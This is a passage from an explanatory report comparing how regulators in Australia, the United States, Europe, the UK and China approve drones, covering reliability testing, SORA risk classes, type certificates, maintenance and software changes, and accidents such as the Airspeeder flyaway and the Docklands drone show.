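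Shorter tests can still provide part of the evidence. If CASA agreed to 300 hours for the pipeline drone at SAIL IV, completing them without a failure would support a rate of one in 100 hours. The design standard, the safety assessment and the software evidence would have to justify the remaining factor of 100.

The test is also harder to pass than the formula suggests. To have a 90% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a failure, a drone must lose control only about once in 28,500 hours on average. Statistically, the designer could continue after one failure, but would then need about 4,700 hours in total to support the same claim.

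The calculation depends on several assumptions that a test can easily break:

- **The failure rate stays constant.** Ten drones flying 300 hours each make 3,000 hours, but if a servo wears out after 800 hours, none of them will reveal it.
- **The test resembles the work.** Mild coastal weather says little about a 45-degree day inland, and ten drones repeating one route may never meet the conditions that trigger a software fault.
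- **The drone does not change.** A new autopilot version can introduce a fault that the earlier hours could not have shown.
- **The crew is typical.** SORA's rate includes losses of control caused by people, and a manufacturer's test pilots probably make fewer mistakes than its customers.
- **The designer counts every flight.** Someone who restarts the clock after each failure will eventually get a clean run. A drone that loses control once in 1,000 hours would take about 19,000 hours on average to produce 3,000 clean ones.

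The last problem is the easiest for a regulator to prevent, by agreeing on the test plan in advance and requiring a report of every flight. Restarting the test after a failure is legitimate if the designer has found and fixed the cause, but the regulator then has to judge whether the fix worked.

### The Matternet M2

The FAA relied heavily on this kind of testing when it issued a type certificate for the M2, a four-rotor delivery drone from the American company Matternet. The drone weighs 29 pounds (13 kg) with its load. No existing airworthiness code fitted the M2, so the FAA put it in a special class with its own criteria. The agency calls the central requirement "durability and reliability".

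The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020), a proposal for the M2 delivery drone, called for tests to demonstrate several functions, including regaining command after losing the control link, powering every system on board, and letting the pilot safely abandon a flight. The FAA originally linked durability and reliability to the population density below the drone. In its final criteria for the Wingcopter 198, another delivery drone in the same programme, the FAA (2022) instead linked them to the limits on the drone's operating environment.

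The test flights must cover all the conditions in which the drone will operate, including the worst combinations of factors such as weight, wind and temperature. No failure during these flights may lead to a loss of flight, control or containment, or to an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. The designer must also introduce faults deliberately. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5, tests must show that a probable failure "will not result in a loss of containment or control". In Australia, an applicant at SAIL III may address this kind of failure by reasoned argument instead.

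Matternet applied for a type certificate on 18 May 2018 and received it in September 2022. *How Matternet’s drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification*, an account by Matternet's law firm, Hogan Lovells, says the FAA reviewed the design, the components and tests "over thousands of flights". The FAA also had to write a noise rule for this one model, because American law requires noise standards before the agency can issue a type certificate.

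Matternet said the evaluation "proves the safety and reliability" of the M2, but the flight tests alone would support a more modest claim. If there were 5,000 flights of 20 minutes each, all without a relevant failure, the total of about 1,700 hours would support a rate of at most one failure in roughly 560 hours. That is between SORA's assumed rates for SAIL II and SAIL III. The drone's low weight, proposed 400-foot ceiling and other operating limits have to provide much of the remaining protection. A type certificate for a small drone can therefore rest on far less evidence about failure rates than one for an airliner.

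### Declarations under the proposed Part 108

Under the proposed Part 108, the manufacturer would test its drone against consensus standards, and the FAA would no longer make a finding for each design. Industry specialists and other interested parties write these standards together in bodies such as ASTM, and the FAA would decide in advance whether a standard was an acceptable way to meet the rule. After testing, the manufacturer would file a declaration of compliance. The FAA's "airworthiness acceptance" of that declaration would allow operators to use the model. The United States already relies on manufacturers' statements that light-sport aeroplanes meet consensus standards.

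The proposal would make a declaration more useful than it is under SORA. The pipeline drone's manufacturer could file once and sell the aircraft to any qualified operator, whereas each Australian operator has to submit evidence with its own application. More would also depend on the declaration being correct, since the proposal covers drones ten times as heavy as the pipeline drone.

The FAA would have its main chance to prevent design problems when it reviewed the standard. A gap in the standard could affect every model that followed it. The companies that help write it have an interest in requirements they can afford to meet, but they also know the most about how their drones fail. The approach seems reasonable if the FAA audits manufacturers and withdraws acceptance when a declaration proves false. Without audits, some designs might not be independently checked before an accident.

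### Declarations and design reviews in Europe

Europe uses both declarations and regulator reviews, depending on the SAIL. EASA originally planned to review designs at both SAIL III and SAIL IV, but it now accepts declarations at SAIL III. According to EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS*, the designer follows the agency's published method for each design objective and signs the matching form. A designer that prefers to rely on functional tests asks the national authority for guidance.

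On EASA's form for maintenance instructions, *Declaration of Compliance in Accordance with SAIL III MoC to SORA OSO#03*, the company's accountable manager declares "under my sole responsibility" that a named model complies, and identifies the documents that define its hardware and software. This ties the claim to one configuration and gives the authorities someone to hold responsible if it is false, but it does not provide an independent check of the engineering.

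EASA has published these methods in stages. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* reported that drafts on the manufacturer's organisation and the flight manual, open for comment until September 2025, would complete the set.

A declaration does not always lead to quick approval. In 2026, the operator CATUAV obtained Spain's first SAIL III authorisation, for urban deliveries with RigiTech's Eiger 3 drone. Spain's aviation authority applied EASA's new methods, and RigiTech supplied the technical basis for the aircraft. CATUAV said the work had taken nearly a year, according to sUAS News' *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain’s First SAIL III Authorization* (2026).

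At the same level, the United Kingdom assesses the aircraft separately from the operation. Manna, a delivery company that already held an operational authorisation, received the first SAIL III Mark Certificate from the UK regulator in July 2026, after an independent validation of its aircraft. Manna said in *Manna Becomes First to Receive a SAIL III Mark Certificate* (sUAS News, 2026) that its future applications would need less technical assessment and could deal mainly with where and how it planned to fly. The certificate gives a manufacturer a reusable assessment of the design, one of the main advantages of a type certificate, without full certification.

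At SAIL IV, EASA reviews the design and issues a design verification report. EASA's *Guidelines on Design verification for UAS operated in the ‘specific’ category* (2023) also require a report for a high-robustness mitigation that depends on the design, and for enhanced containment if the designer has no accepted way to declare compliance. The process resembles type certification:

1. The designer describes a typical operation and scores it with SORA.
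2. The designer proposes a set of requirements, normally from EASA's special condition for light drones, and a plan for showing compliance with each.
3. EASA agrees to the requirements and the plan.
4. The designer carries out the tests and analysis, and EASA reviews the results.
5. EASA issues the report, with the limitations and assumptions under which it is valid.

The report has less legal force than a type certificate. EASA states that it has "no technical objection" to the parts it has verified, but it does not certify or approve the drone, or approve the operation. The national authority can rely on the report when deciding on an operator's application. A manufacturer can still apply voluntarily for a type certificate.

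EASA charges by the hour and expects to spend no more than 180 working hours a year on a typical project, or about four and a half weeks for one specialist. Such a short review must concentrate on the most important evidence. EASA checks that detect-and-avoid equipment is safely installed and that the drone responds quickly enough to commands, but the national authority has to judge whether the equipment would keep the drone away from other aircraft.

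Where EASA has not finished developing an accepted method, designers also have to propose their own and persuade the agency to accept it. EASA's *Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS* lists work on structural durability, materials, and low and medium containment under SORA 2.5 as "ongoing". The French company Thales received the first design verification report for a complete drone system, its UAS100, according to ASDNews' *Thales Obtains the 1st Design Verification Report* (2024).

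For the pipeline drone, moving from SAIL IV to SAIL III would therefore matter even more in Europe than in Australia. If the operator could reach SAIL III by showing that most residents would be away, the manufacturer could sign declarations instead of submitting the design to EASA. In Australia, CASA would still assess evidence on environmental conditions at SAIL III.

### The Carbonix approval

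Carbonix's aircraft is close to the worked example. In a notice about planned survey flights near Bathurst, Carbonix (2026) described an 80 kg vertical-takeoff drone with a 6 m wingspan. In a speech in early 2026, the head of CASA said the authority had "just granted" its first SAIL III approval, for a 6 m powered-lift aircraft from an unnamed Australian company. The description fits Carbonix, which announced its approval in July.

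Carbonix had to provide evidence on the drone's structure, propulsion, electronics and software, and on its manufacturing, maintenance, supply chain and operational documents, according to DroneLife's *Carbonix and CASA Certify First SAIL III Drone in Australia* (2026). This is a wide review for SAIL III, where OSO #04 does not apply and the system safety objective calls for a declaration. Part of the reason is that SAIL III has other requirements, such as medium-robustness maintenance and high-robustness operating procedures.

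Timing probably also contributed to the "years of work" that Australian Flying reported. If the speech did refer to Carbonix, CASA granted the approval before it published its draft airworthiness guidance in April, so the company and the regulator would have had to work out between themselves much of what counted as acceptable evidence. Later applicants should have an easier time, though the guidance is still a draft and Carbonix's is the only completed Australian case at this level.

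The approval led to permission for pipeline inspections in the Surat Basin. Under AusSORA, a 6 m drone starts at ground risk class 4 over land with fewer than five people per square kilometre. In air risk class b, that gives SAIL III without the operator having to claim that residents are away. Over a town in the same region, the drone would normally be in ground risk class 7, so an operator at SAIL III would have to route flights around the town.

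Carbonix also has to deal with local air traffic. In *BVLOS RPAS Survey Operations in Rural Qld*, a notice to airspace users, Huang asked about crop spraying, cattle mustering, medical flights and seasonal flying in the basin. Carbonix cannot answer those questions with its evidence about the aircraft's structure and avionics, and the answers may differ at the next site.

The designer of the example pipeline drone would find some of the technical evidence harder to produce. Carbonix's aircraft has lift motors as well as wings, and Tarre reported that its communications include a redundant satellite link. The pipeline drone has neither the lift motors nor the satellite link, so its designer would have to rely more on a dependable engine and a safe response to a lost link.

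Carbonix is working towards SAIL IV, which it says would open up more complex airspace. This fits SORA's scoring, which requires at least SAIL IV for air risk class c, even over empty land. At SAIL IV, the company would also have to meet OSO #04, including its flight tests.

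## When a certificate of airworthiness or type certificate is still required

The 60 kg pipeline drone and Carbonix's 80 kg aircraft can operate commercially without a certificate of airworthiness because Australian law exempts every drone up to 150 kg. Heavier drones had no such exemption until CASA changed its rules in 2026. In Europe, an uncrewed aircraft still needs a type certificate if its risk score is high enough or if it carries passengers.

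### The old Australian rule for large drones

Australia's Civil Aviation Act forbids flying an aircraft without a certificate of airworthiness unless the regulations authorise the flight. For a large drone, the regulations accepted only a restricted or an experimental certificate. CASA issues these certificates to aircraft that do not meet the international standards in Annex 8 but can fly safely under stated conditions.

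A drone could get a restricted certificate only if its design already had a type certificate in the restricted category. CASA's *Remotely piloted aircraft systems* (2024) describes two ways to qualify. The design could meet the ordinary requirements for crewed aircraft, apart from any that CASA considered inappropriate for the job, or it could belong to a type that the armed forces of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom or the United States had accepted and that was later modified for civil work. The designer also had to consider standards for equipment that crewed aircraft lack, such as the control link, the ground station and the flight termination system.

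The restricted category covers only some kinds of aerial work, and CASA noted that commercial cargo delivery is not one of them. A company with a 200 kg delivery drone could not use this certificate for its business, however thoroughly it had tested the aircraft.

An experimental certificate does not require a type certificate, but it mainly supports research, development and testing, and usually lasts for a limited time. CASA called it an interim approach while it worked on a commercial route for large drones. A manufacturer could therefore develop an aircraft under an experimental certificate and then have no practical way to operate it commercially.

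The old rule also did not accept a standard certificate of airworthiness, the kind that ordinary aeroplanes hold, even if a manufacturer had shown that its large drone met a higher standard than the restricted category required. CASA described the Australian regulations as "uniquely prescriptive" and generally more restrictive than those of comparable countries.

In its 2024 guidance, CASA had already undertaken to adapt type certification requirements to the risk, which makes its complaint that type certification was disproportionate less convincing. It said, for example, that a 150 kg drone flying below 400 feet over thinly populated land would face lighter standards than a 5,000 kg drone in controlled airspace over a city. The old rule therefore allowed a modest certification basis, but it did not let CASA waive the type certificate, even when a risk assessment had already resolved the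 safety question.

### What the 2026 reform allows

*CASA to ease certification of large drones* (Nelson, 2026) reported in July that the new rules would take effect on 29 September. The legal instrument is probably the Department of Infrastructure's *Civil Aviation Legislation Amendment (Minor Changes) Regulations 2026* (2026), dated 29 June, because CASA's draft delayed commencement until three months after registration, and 29 September is three months after 29 June.

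The reform adds two options to the two that already existed:

| Certificate | Allowed before | Evidence about the design | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Yes | No type certificate | Research, development and testing |
| Restricted | Yes | Type certificate in the restricted category | Certain kinds of aerial work |
| Standard | No | Type certificate, usually in the special class | Operations within the certificate's limits |
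| None | No | The operator's risk assessment | Flights with nobody aboard that CASA has approved |

CASA expects the first change to benefit mainly drones certified in the special class, which covers designs that fit no existing code. An operator flying with a certificate must obey its conditions. Under CASA's draft *Civil Aviation Safety Amendment (Minor Changes) Regulations 2025* (2025), breaching them would be a strict liability offence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent. The maximum fine would be 50 penalty units, the units Australian law uses to set fines.

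The conditions for flying without a certificate belong in the Part 101 Manual of Standards, which CASA planned to amend before the reform took effect. The consultation draft, CASA's *Part 101 (Unmanned Aircraft and Rockets) Manual of Standards 2019 Amendment Instrument* (2025), has three, and the final wording may differ:

- The drone carries no occupants.
- The operator has carried out a risk assessment and is satisfied that the drone's design and construction suit the flight, and that the flight would not harm the safety of other airspace users or people below.
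- CASA has approved the operation without a certificate.

The second condition depends on whether the operator "is satisfied", which is a weak test by itself because an operator could be sincerely satisfied and still be wrong. The protection therefore comes mainly from CASA's approval, and depends on how closely CASA examines the assessment. CASA's explanation of the proposal was firmer than the draft, calling for an "acceptable" assessment that "shows" the drone is suitable.

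The safety wording also needs interpretation, because every flight adds some risk. CASA explained that the operation must maintain the level of safety the legislation intends for that kind of activity. An operator can demonstrate this with SORA or another method that CASA accepts.

A large drone may also fly without a certificate under a special flight permit, which CASA grants for particular purposes. Operators with existing certificates can keep using them.

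### High-risk flights without a certificate

The draft conditions contain no limit on weight, height or population density. CASA's explanations of when a certificate would still be necessary differ. In its consultation survey, *Proposed Part 101 amendments* (2025), CASA wrote that high-risk operations of large drones would still need one. But in its fuller explanation, CASA said it intended to allow "higher risk operations" without a certificate, including flights over people, beyond visual line of sight and near other aircraft, subject to a risk assessment and its approval.

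The two statements can be reconciled if "high risk" means whatever remains too dangerous after the operator has added safety measures. CASA would then have to decide case by case which operations are high risk. SORA offers a natural boundary, because an operation with a final ground risk class above 7 is outside its scope. If CASA adopted that boundary for large drones, applicants would know before they spent money on a design whether they needed a type certificate.

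CASA's examples of flights that should not need a certificate are farm work in remote areas and flights by a drone with a reliable flight termination system and geofence. CASA noted that a manufacturer can have this equipment certified without certifying the whole aircraft. A drone with this equipment could fly in much busier places than a remote farm. Its safety would depend on the equipment working when the rest of the drone has failed, so it would be less safe if they shared a power supply.

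Operators may still have to wait to fly commercially without a certificate, because CASA said before the rules took effect that it was "continuing to work through other operational requirements" for these flights. Its long-term plan had also listed the commercial route for these aircraft as under investigation. Operators also still need a ReOC, registration, licensed pilots and approved maintenance arrangements. CASA assesses the chief remote pilot and, only for large drones, the person in charge of maintenance.

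### The consultation

CASA consulted from 21 October to 21 November 2025 and received five responses from owners, operators, manufacturers and representative organisations. According to CASA, the respondents strongly supported the change and broadly agreed that the old rules had held back innovation and larger operations. CASA's summary records no objection to removing the certificate requirement.

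The respondents attached conditions to their support. They wanted risk assessments to include a proper airworthiness assessment by competent people. Several supported SORA on the understanding that CASA would develop it to be practical for industry, and they asked CASA to accept other methods too.

CASA replied that it would go ahead, publish explanatory material and continue to develop SORA with industry. It had already agreed to accept other methods. The request for competent assessors is harder to meet with guidance, because the draft conditions do not say who may judge a drone's design. In type certification, the regulator's engineers make that judgement. An operator of a large drone may employ good pilots but nobody qualified to assess a wing spar, so CASA should set a minimum qualification for assessors.

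Five responses are also weak evidence of agreement. The number may be low because most drone operators have no aircraft above 150 kg, but most respondents stood to gain.

### A 400 kg pipeline drone

Suppose the pipeline operator replaces its drone with a larger one that could carry heavier sensors and fly much further. The new drone weighs 400 kg, has a wingspan of 11 m and reaches 40 m/s. At top speed it has 320,000 joules of kinetic energy, about 12 times as much as the original drone.

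Under the old rule, the manufacturer would need a restricted-category type certificate and then a restricted certificate for each aircraft. An experimental certificate would cover the test flights but not a permanent inspection service.

Under the new rule, the operator can apply without either document. If it uses AusSORA, the wingspan puts the drone in the 20 m column, one column above the original drone. The requirements then depend on where it flies, assuming air risk class b and no mitigations:

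| Land below | People per km² | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote desert | Under 0.5 | 4 | III |
| Forest and large farms | Under 5 | 5 | IV |
| Small farms | Under 50 | 6 | V |
| Homes on lots of 1 acre or more | Under 500 | 7 | VI |
| Suburbs | Under 5,000 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The reform would save the manufacturer a great deal for flights over remote desert. At SAIL III, the manufacturer would declare that it meets the system safety objective and would not need to follow an airworthiness design standard.

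Avoiding a type certificate saves much less for flights over small farms. At SAIL V, CASA's draft airworthiness guidance does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic failure condition, so a voltage regulator that powered every radio and the satellite receiver would be unacceptable, however reliable it was. CASA would also validate the system safety evidence. The manufacturer would still have to do much of the engineering that a type certificate requires, for an approval that covers one operator.

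The operator has two ways to reduce these requirements. The first is to calculate the drone's critical area instead of relying on its wingspan. JARUS's formula gives about 490 m² without a reduction for obstacles. The limit for the 8 m column is 650 m², so the operator could ask to use that column. The drone would then be class 5 over small farms and need SAIL IV, the same result as for the 60 kg drone. This relies on the printed table, which is more lenient than the formula, where the raw score of 5.4 rounds up to 6.

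The second way is to declare that nine in ten residents will be away, which lowers the class by one more. If CASA accepted both claims, a 400 kg aircraft could fly over inhabited farms at SAIL III.

SORA's ground risk formula accounts for weight only through the distance a crashing aircraft slides, and it assumes that a person indoors may be safe. A 400 kg aircraft travelling at 40 m/s could come through the roof of a farmhouse. The old rule was crude, but it required someone to examine the design of every large drone. For drones over 150 kg, CASA can keep that protection by refusing unsupported claims that residents are safe indoors.

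The same aircraft would not need a certificate of airworthiness under the proposed American Part 108 either, because it weighs 882 pounds, which is below the 1,320-pound limit.

### Type certificates in Europe

European law separates the certification of a drone from the certification of an operation. Flights in the certified category, such as those carrying passengers, need both. In the specific category, Article 40 of Regulation 2019/945 requires a certified design if the authority finds that the risk cannot be controlled without one, but the operator continues to work under an ordinary authorisation. If certifying the drone would not be enough, the authority can move the whole operation into the certified category.

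The requirement for a certified drone in the specific category matters most at SAIL V and VI, where EASA expects a type certificate instead of the design verification report it issues at SAIL IV. For the 400 kg drone over small farms, choosing the 20 m or the 8 m column would therefore decide whether the manufacturer needed a type certificate. Australia's reform makes no comparable distinction, because under its draft guidance CASA would examine more evidence within the operator's application at SAIL V and VI.

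A European type certificate for a light drone differs from one for an ordinary aeroplane. The designer usually starts from EASA's special condition for light drones, which covers aircraft up to 600 kg with nobody aboard. The designer describes the intended operation and scores its risk, and the score affects how strict the requirements are. The certificate is therefore sound only for operations like the one the designer described.

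Suppose the 400 kg drone gets its certificate for flights over small farms at SAIL V. A buyer then wants to fly it along a pipeline to a terminal next to a village with 300 people per square kilometre. Those flights would be SAIL VI, where EASA's limit for each catastrophic failure condition is ten times stricter, so the existing evidence might not be enough. The manufacturer would have to extend the certification, or the buyer would have to keep the drone away from the village.

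Unlike the light-drone certificate, certification under Part 23 does not bar an aeroplane from flying over a village. But the light-drone certificate keeps one major benefit of type certification, since every operator whose flights fit its description can rely on the same finding.

The EU has adopted its rules for certified drones in stages. In 2024 it adopted Regulation 2024/1108, which adapts design certification procedures to drones, and Regulation 2024/1107, which covers their continuing airworthiness. EASA planned the operating rules around three types of certified operation: cargo flights on instruments between aerodromes, uncrewed city flights with passengers or cargo, and city flights by electric air taxis with a pilot on board. The 2024 package included operating rules for the piloted air taxis but left uncrewed passenger flights to later rulemaking. A manufacturer could therefore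 begin certifying a pilotless air taxi in Europe before knowing all the rules its customers would fly under.

### Why passengers bring certification back

Risk-based approval works poorly for passengers because the central calculation in SORA includes deaths on the ground but not on board. Suppose a two-seat aircraft loses control once in 100,000 flight hours, the rate SORA assumes at SAIL V, and each loss of control kills both passengers. That would mean 20 deaths per million flight hours, compared with SORA's target of one, even over a desert where almost no deaths on the ground are expected.

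Passengers also rule out flight termination as a safety measure, and they make the loss of the aircraft catastrophic wherever it happens.

The risk-based routes therefore do not cover aircraft that carry people. CASA's draft excludes all "occupants", so an operator could not avoid the rule by calling the person on board an observer. A ReOC does not authorise passenger flights either. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes that the proposed Part 108 in the United States would not allow drones to carry people. A company that wants to carry passengers without a pilot needs a type certificate, and no established airworthiness code was written for such an aircraft.

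### EHang's EH216-S

China's aviation regulator was the first to certify an uncrewed aircraft that carries passengers, the EH216-S, made by the Guangzhou company EHang. The electric aircraft has two seats, 16 propellers, a maximum take-off weight of 620 kg and a range of about 30 km. The passengers have no flight controls. The aircraft follows a planned route while staff at a ground station monitor it.

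The regulator accepted EHang's application in January 2021. No existing code suited the aircraft, so the regulator wrote special conditions for this one model and adopted them in February 2022. They cover familiar subjects such as flight performance, structure and propulsion, but also the data link and the ground control station, so the certification includes ground equipment as well as the aircraft.

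EHang then followed the same certification sequence as the maker of an ordinary aeroplane. It received the type certificate in October 2023, a standard certificate of airworthiness for an individual aircraft that December and a production certificate in April 2024. In March 2025 the regulator issued operator certificates to an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou and a joint venture in Hefei.

The first commercial approvals were for sightseeing and similar flights at designated sites in those two cities, not for an air taxi service to destinations that passengers choose. At a fixed site, the operator can survey the route, keep the ground below clear and choose emergency landing places in advance. The regulator therefore combined a type certificate with the kind of local restriction that SORA uses.

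The case shows that traditional certification can accommodate an aircraft with no cockpit if the regulator writes requirements for it. It is weaker evidence that the aircraft would be safe enough for general use, because short flights from prepared sites rarely involve unexpected traffic or a diversion across a city. Another country would also find it harder to accept requirements written for one model than a shared code such as Part 23, because its regulator would have to decide whether each requirement was strict enough.

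### Wisk's American application

In 2022 Wisk, a California company owned by Boeing, presented its Generation 6, an electric air taxi with four passenger seats and no pilot, as a candidate for an FAA type certificate. The full-size aircraft first flew in December 2025. The FAA has not certified it, and Wisk has aimed to carry passengers around the end of the decade.

Wisk wants its aircraft to fly between different sites in airspace shared with other aircraft. Even with a type certificate, the aircraft would need new rules or exemptions before it could carry paying passengers. American flight rules give the pilot in command final responsibility for a flight and require pilots to see and avoid other traffic. The special operating rules that the FAA adopted for air taxis in 2024 were written for aircraft with a pilot on board.

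The company chose software that follows written procedures instead of using a neural network, which makes it easier to certify under DO-178C. However, somebody has to foresee each emergency and write a procedure for it, whereas an airliner's crew can improvise when a failure does not match the checklist.

People on the ground would each supervise several Wisk aircraft and could intervene in their flights. This meets the legal definition of automated flight, as does the EH216-S's operation while its ground staff can give it commands. Neither project would require a regulator to approve a passenger aircraft with no human supervision. But if the radio link drops ten minutes before landing, nobody can intervene for those ten minutes, so the certification basis has to cover autonomous flight for at least that long, including any second failure during that time.

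## Maintenance, changes and accidents after approval

A type certificate or a SORA assessment describes an aircraft at the time of approval. Parts then wear out, the manufacturer changes the software, and people build houses under the route. Regulators have long-established ways of handling such changes to certified aircraft, but under a risk-based approval each operator does more of this work.

### Changes to a certified aircraft

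When a defect is reported in one aircraft of a certified type, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive that requires a repair to all of them. The regulator also controls design changes. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, handling or anything else that affects airworthiness. Any other change is major, and the manufacturer must show that the altered aircraft still meets its certification basis. Another company can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which covers only its own modification, such as a camera mount.

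### Changes under a risk-based approval

Because the pipeline drone has no certified type to conform to, its operator keeps the approval valid by following CASA's conditions and its own operations manual, and by making sure the risk assessment remains accurate. If new houses raise the density under the route from 40 to 60 people per square kilometre, the ground risk class rises from 5 to 6 and the SAIL from IV to V. A new 9 m wing would have the same effect by moving the drone into the next size column. A software update doesn't change the ground risk class or the SAIL, but it can undermine the evidence that the drone is reliable enough for its SAIL.

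EU law requires an operator to apply for an updated authorisation if it significantly changes the operation or its safety measures. In the United States, a delivery company may need the FAA's agreement to serve a new city. For example, the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* concerns Amazon's request to add Detroit to its operations specifications, which set out what an air carrier may do. Australian applicants have less guidance, and some asked CASA during its 2026 consultation how it would treat later changes to a drone.

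SORA covers maintenance in operational safety objective 3 (OSO #03). CASA cites JARUS's Annex E for the detailed criteria, which become stricter in three steps:

| SAIL | What the operator must do | How it proves this |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Have competent, authorised staff follow written instructions | Maintenance log and list of authorised staff |
| III and IV | Also schedule maintenance under a programme, and have someone authorised for that model release the drone to fly | Programme based on a standard the authority accepts |
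| V and VI | Also work to a maintenance procedures manual | Independent validation and recurrent training |

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses the same three steps. Under the CAA's *OSO 3*, even an operator at SAIL I must define and follow maintenance instructions.

A maintenance schedule needs good data on when parts wear out. Suppose a servo in the pipeline drone wears out after 800 hours. Replacing it at 600 hours would prevent the failure, but an operator flying 500 hours a year would take 19 months to discover the problem, probably in flight. The manufacturer could find out sooner by collecting reports from every customer. It must have arrangements to do so for a certified type, while OSO #03 concentrates on the individual operator's maintenance.

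Australian guidance on this objective is also limited. CASA's *Draft Annex A to AC 101-06 v1.0* omits OSO #03, though CASA may expand the annex later.

### Who may maintain a large drone

People who maintain drones of 150 kg or more in Australia need a maintenance authority from CASA. Under the old procedure, only the Director of Aviation Safety, who heads the agency, could grant it. CASA's *Amendment to CAO 100.24* (2025) proposed letting other CASA officials grant it, to reduce paperwork and delays. Applicants would have to meet the same competency standards as before.

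CASA consulted on the change from 21 October to 18 November 2025 and received four responses, all supportive. In March 2026 it said it would go ahead. Respondents also commented on the competency standards, CASA's resources for assessing applications, and maintenance controllers for medium drones. CASA treated these subjects as outside the consultation.

The amendment should speed up approvals, but it does not settle what a drone mechanic needs to know. That matters more now that CASA has decided to let some large drones fly without a certificate of airworthiness. Nelson reported that maintenance and continuing airworthiness rules would still apply to those drones. But if no regulator has certified the design, the mechanic may be following instructions that only the manufacturer has checked. The amendment is one step towards the "fit for purpose continuing airworthiness policy" for higher-risk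 drones in CASA's long-term plan.

### One software update in both systems

Suppose that after delivery, the pipeline drone's manufacturer finds that the autopilot's airspeed rule rejects correct readings in a strong headwind, and writes an update that allows for wind.

| Step | If the drone had a type certificate | Under a SORA approval at SAIL III |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the change | Almost certainly major, because it affects how the drone flies | The operator checks whether it affects the approval's conditions or evidence |
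| Test it | The developer analyses what else the change could affect and repeats the relevant tests | CASA's draft sets no software grade, so the designer largely chooses the tests |
| Approve it | CASA or someone it has authorised approves the new design | The operator goes back to CASA if the change affects the approval |
| Install it | Every operator must do so if CASA issues an airworthiness directive | Each operator decides, following the manufacturer's advice and its own manual |

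Certification makes the update slower and more expensive for the manufacturer, but one approval covers every customer. Under SORA, ten operators of the same model might each have to decide whether to install the update and whether to tell CASA. SORA has no equivalent of an airworthiness directive, so an operator that missed the manufacturer's email could keep flying with the fault. CASA could restrict that operator's approval, but it would first need to know which software each drone was running.

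Some drones fly under both systems. UPS Flight Forward, a delivery company, told the FAA that it had added a new Matternet control system to its configuration control document, which records the equipment and software in use. It planned to fly the updated M2 under either an exemption or the drone's type certificate.

### The Airspeeder at Goodwood

In July 2019 the Australian company Alauda took a 95 kg electric quadcopter, the Airspeeder Mk II, to Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England for a demonstration. The CAA issued an exemption on 3 July, the day before the flight. The exemption limited the aircraft to 11 m/s and a height of 20 m, so that it would come down short of the spectators if the crew cut the power.

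Alauda's evidence was a safety case it had written itself. According to *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the company rated 16 of 22 hazards as potentially catastrophic and called a radio failure "improbable". It also wrote that the aircraft had passed an airworthiness assessment by CASA, but CASA told investigators it had made no specific assessment. CAA staff had contacted CASA before the flight, but when CASA asked them to get the company's permission first, they decided to rely on what the company had given them. They did not inspect the aircraft or meet the company before issuing the exemption.

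About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft lost its control link. The designers had programmed it to hold its last throttle setting in that situation, so it began to climb. A crew member operated the kill switch, but it failed to stop the motors. The aircraft rose to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and fell when its battery ran down. It hit a field 40 m from occupied houses with about 24,800 joules of energy.

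The AAIB could not determine why the link failed, but it found poor construction and several breaches of the exemption:

- The kill switch used a prototyping board with loose jumper wires, and its design hid any failure until somebody needed it.
- The control electronics came from a second Airspeeder that had landed hard the previous day. Nobody inspected them in detail before the transfer.
- The company had not fitted the height and battery monitoring described in its safety case.
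- The pilot flew at up to 25 m/s, more than twice the limit.

The AAIB made 15 recommendations. It wanted the CAA to examine any unfamiliar drone and watch a test flight before approving it, and to evaluate in detail any onboard system that an operator relies on to control a serious hazard. It also called for data recorders and safety management systems. Most broadly, it recommended design, production, maintenance and reliability standards for every drone that could strike with more than 80 joules of energy. The CAA has since updated its audit process, according to ARPAS-UK's *CAA response to the Airspeeder Incident*.

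SORA might not have led to a closer look at this design. With only participants beneath the flight area and its buffer, the aircraft would be in ground risk class 1 or 2. If temporarily closing the aerodrome kept the air risk low, the flight could have been SAIL I or II, where the six designer objectives do not apply. Containment would then be the main check on the kill switch, because Chichester and a public event with 35,000 visitors were nearby. A regulator that accepted a written claim about containment could repeat the CAA's mistake. In type certification, inspectors would have compared the aircraft with its drawings.

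### The Docklands drone show

On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones, each weighing 725 g, over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour for a light show, and 427 of them ended up in the water. CASA had approved the operation up to a height of 120 m. The operator's safety measures included a wind management plan and an exclusion zone for spectators based on the drones' height and top speed.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) that the wind over the show area was more than twice the drones' limit of 8 m/s. The crew had measured 6 to 7 m/s at ground level but took no reading at show height. The drones could not hold their positions, so they collided and some crossed the geofence. The ground station then lost contact with almost 400 of them.

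The ground station displayed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know about this function and the software gave no warning. The operator's manual required a test flight and a log entry after an update to the drones' firmware, but the operator had no procedure for checking that pilots knew the ground station software. The ATSB recommended that the operator make sure all pilots understand future software changes before flying, and that the manufacturer add a wind alert.

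The pilot had also raised the show above the approved 120 m to clear a boat's mast near the launch site. The pilot noticed the breach before launch but continued after a colleague said nearby buildings gave some shielding. The ATSB did not consider this a cause of the accident, but it shows that a change on site can take a flight outside its approval within minutes.

Another show lost 89 drones at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, and the ATSB (2026) opened an investigation. According to Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*, the operator blamed a positioning fault that triggered automatic landings and said that no drone had left the safety boundary. If none did, containment worked despite the losses.

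### Amazon's MK30

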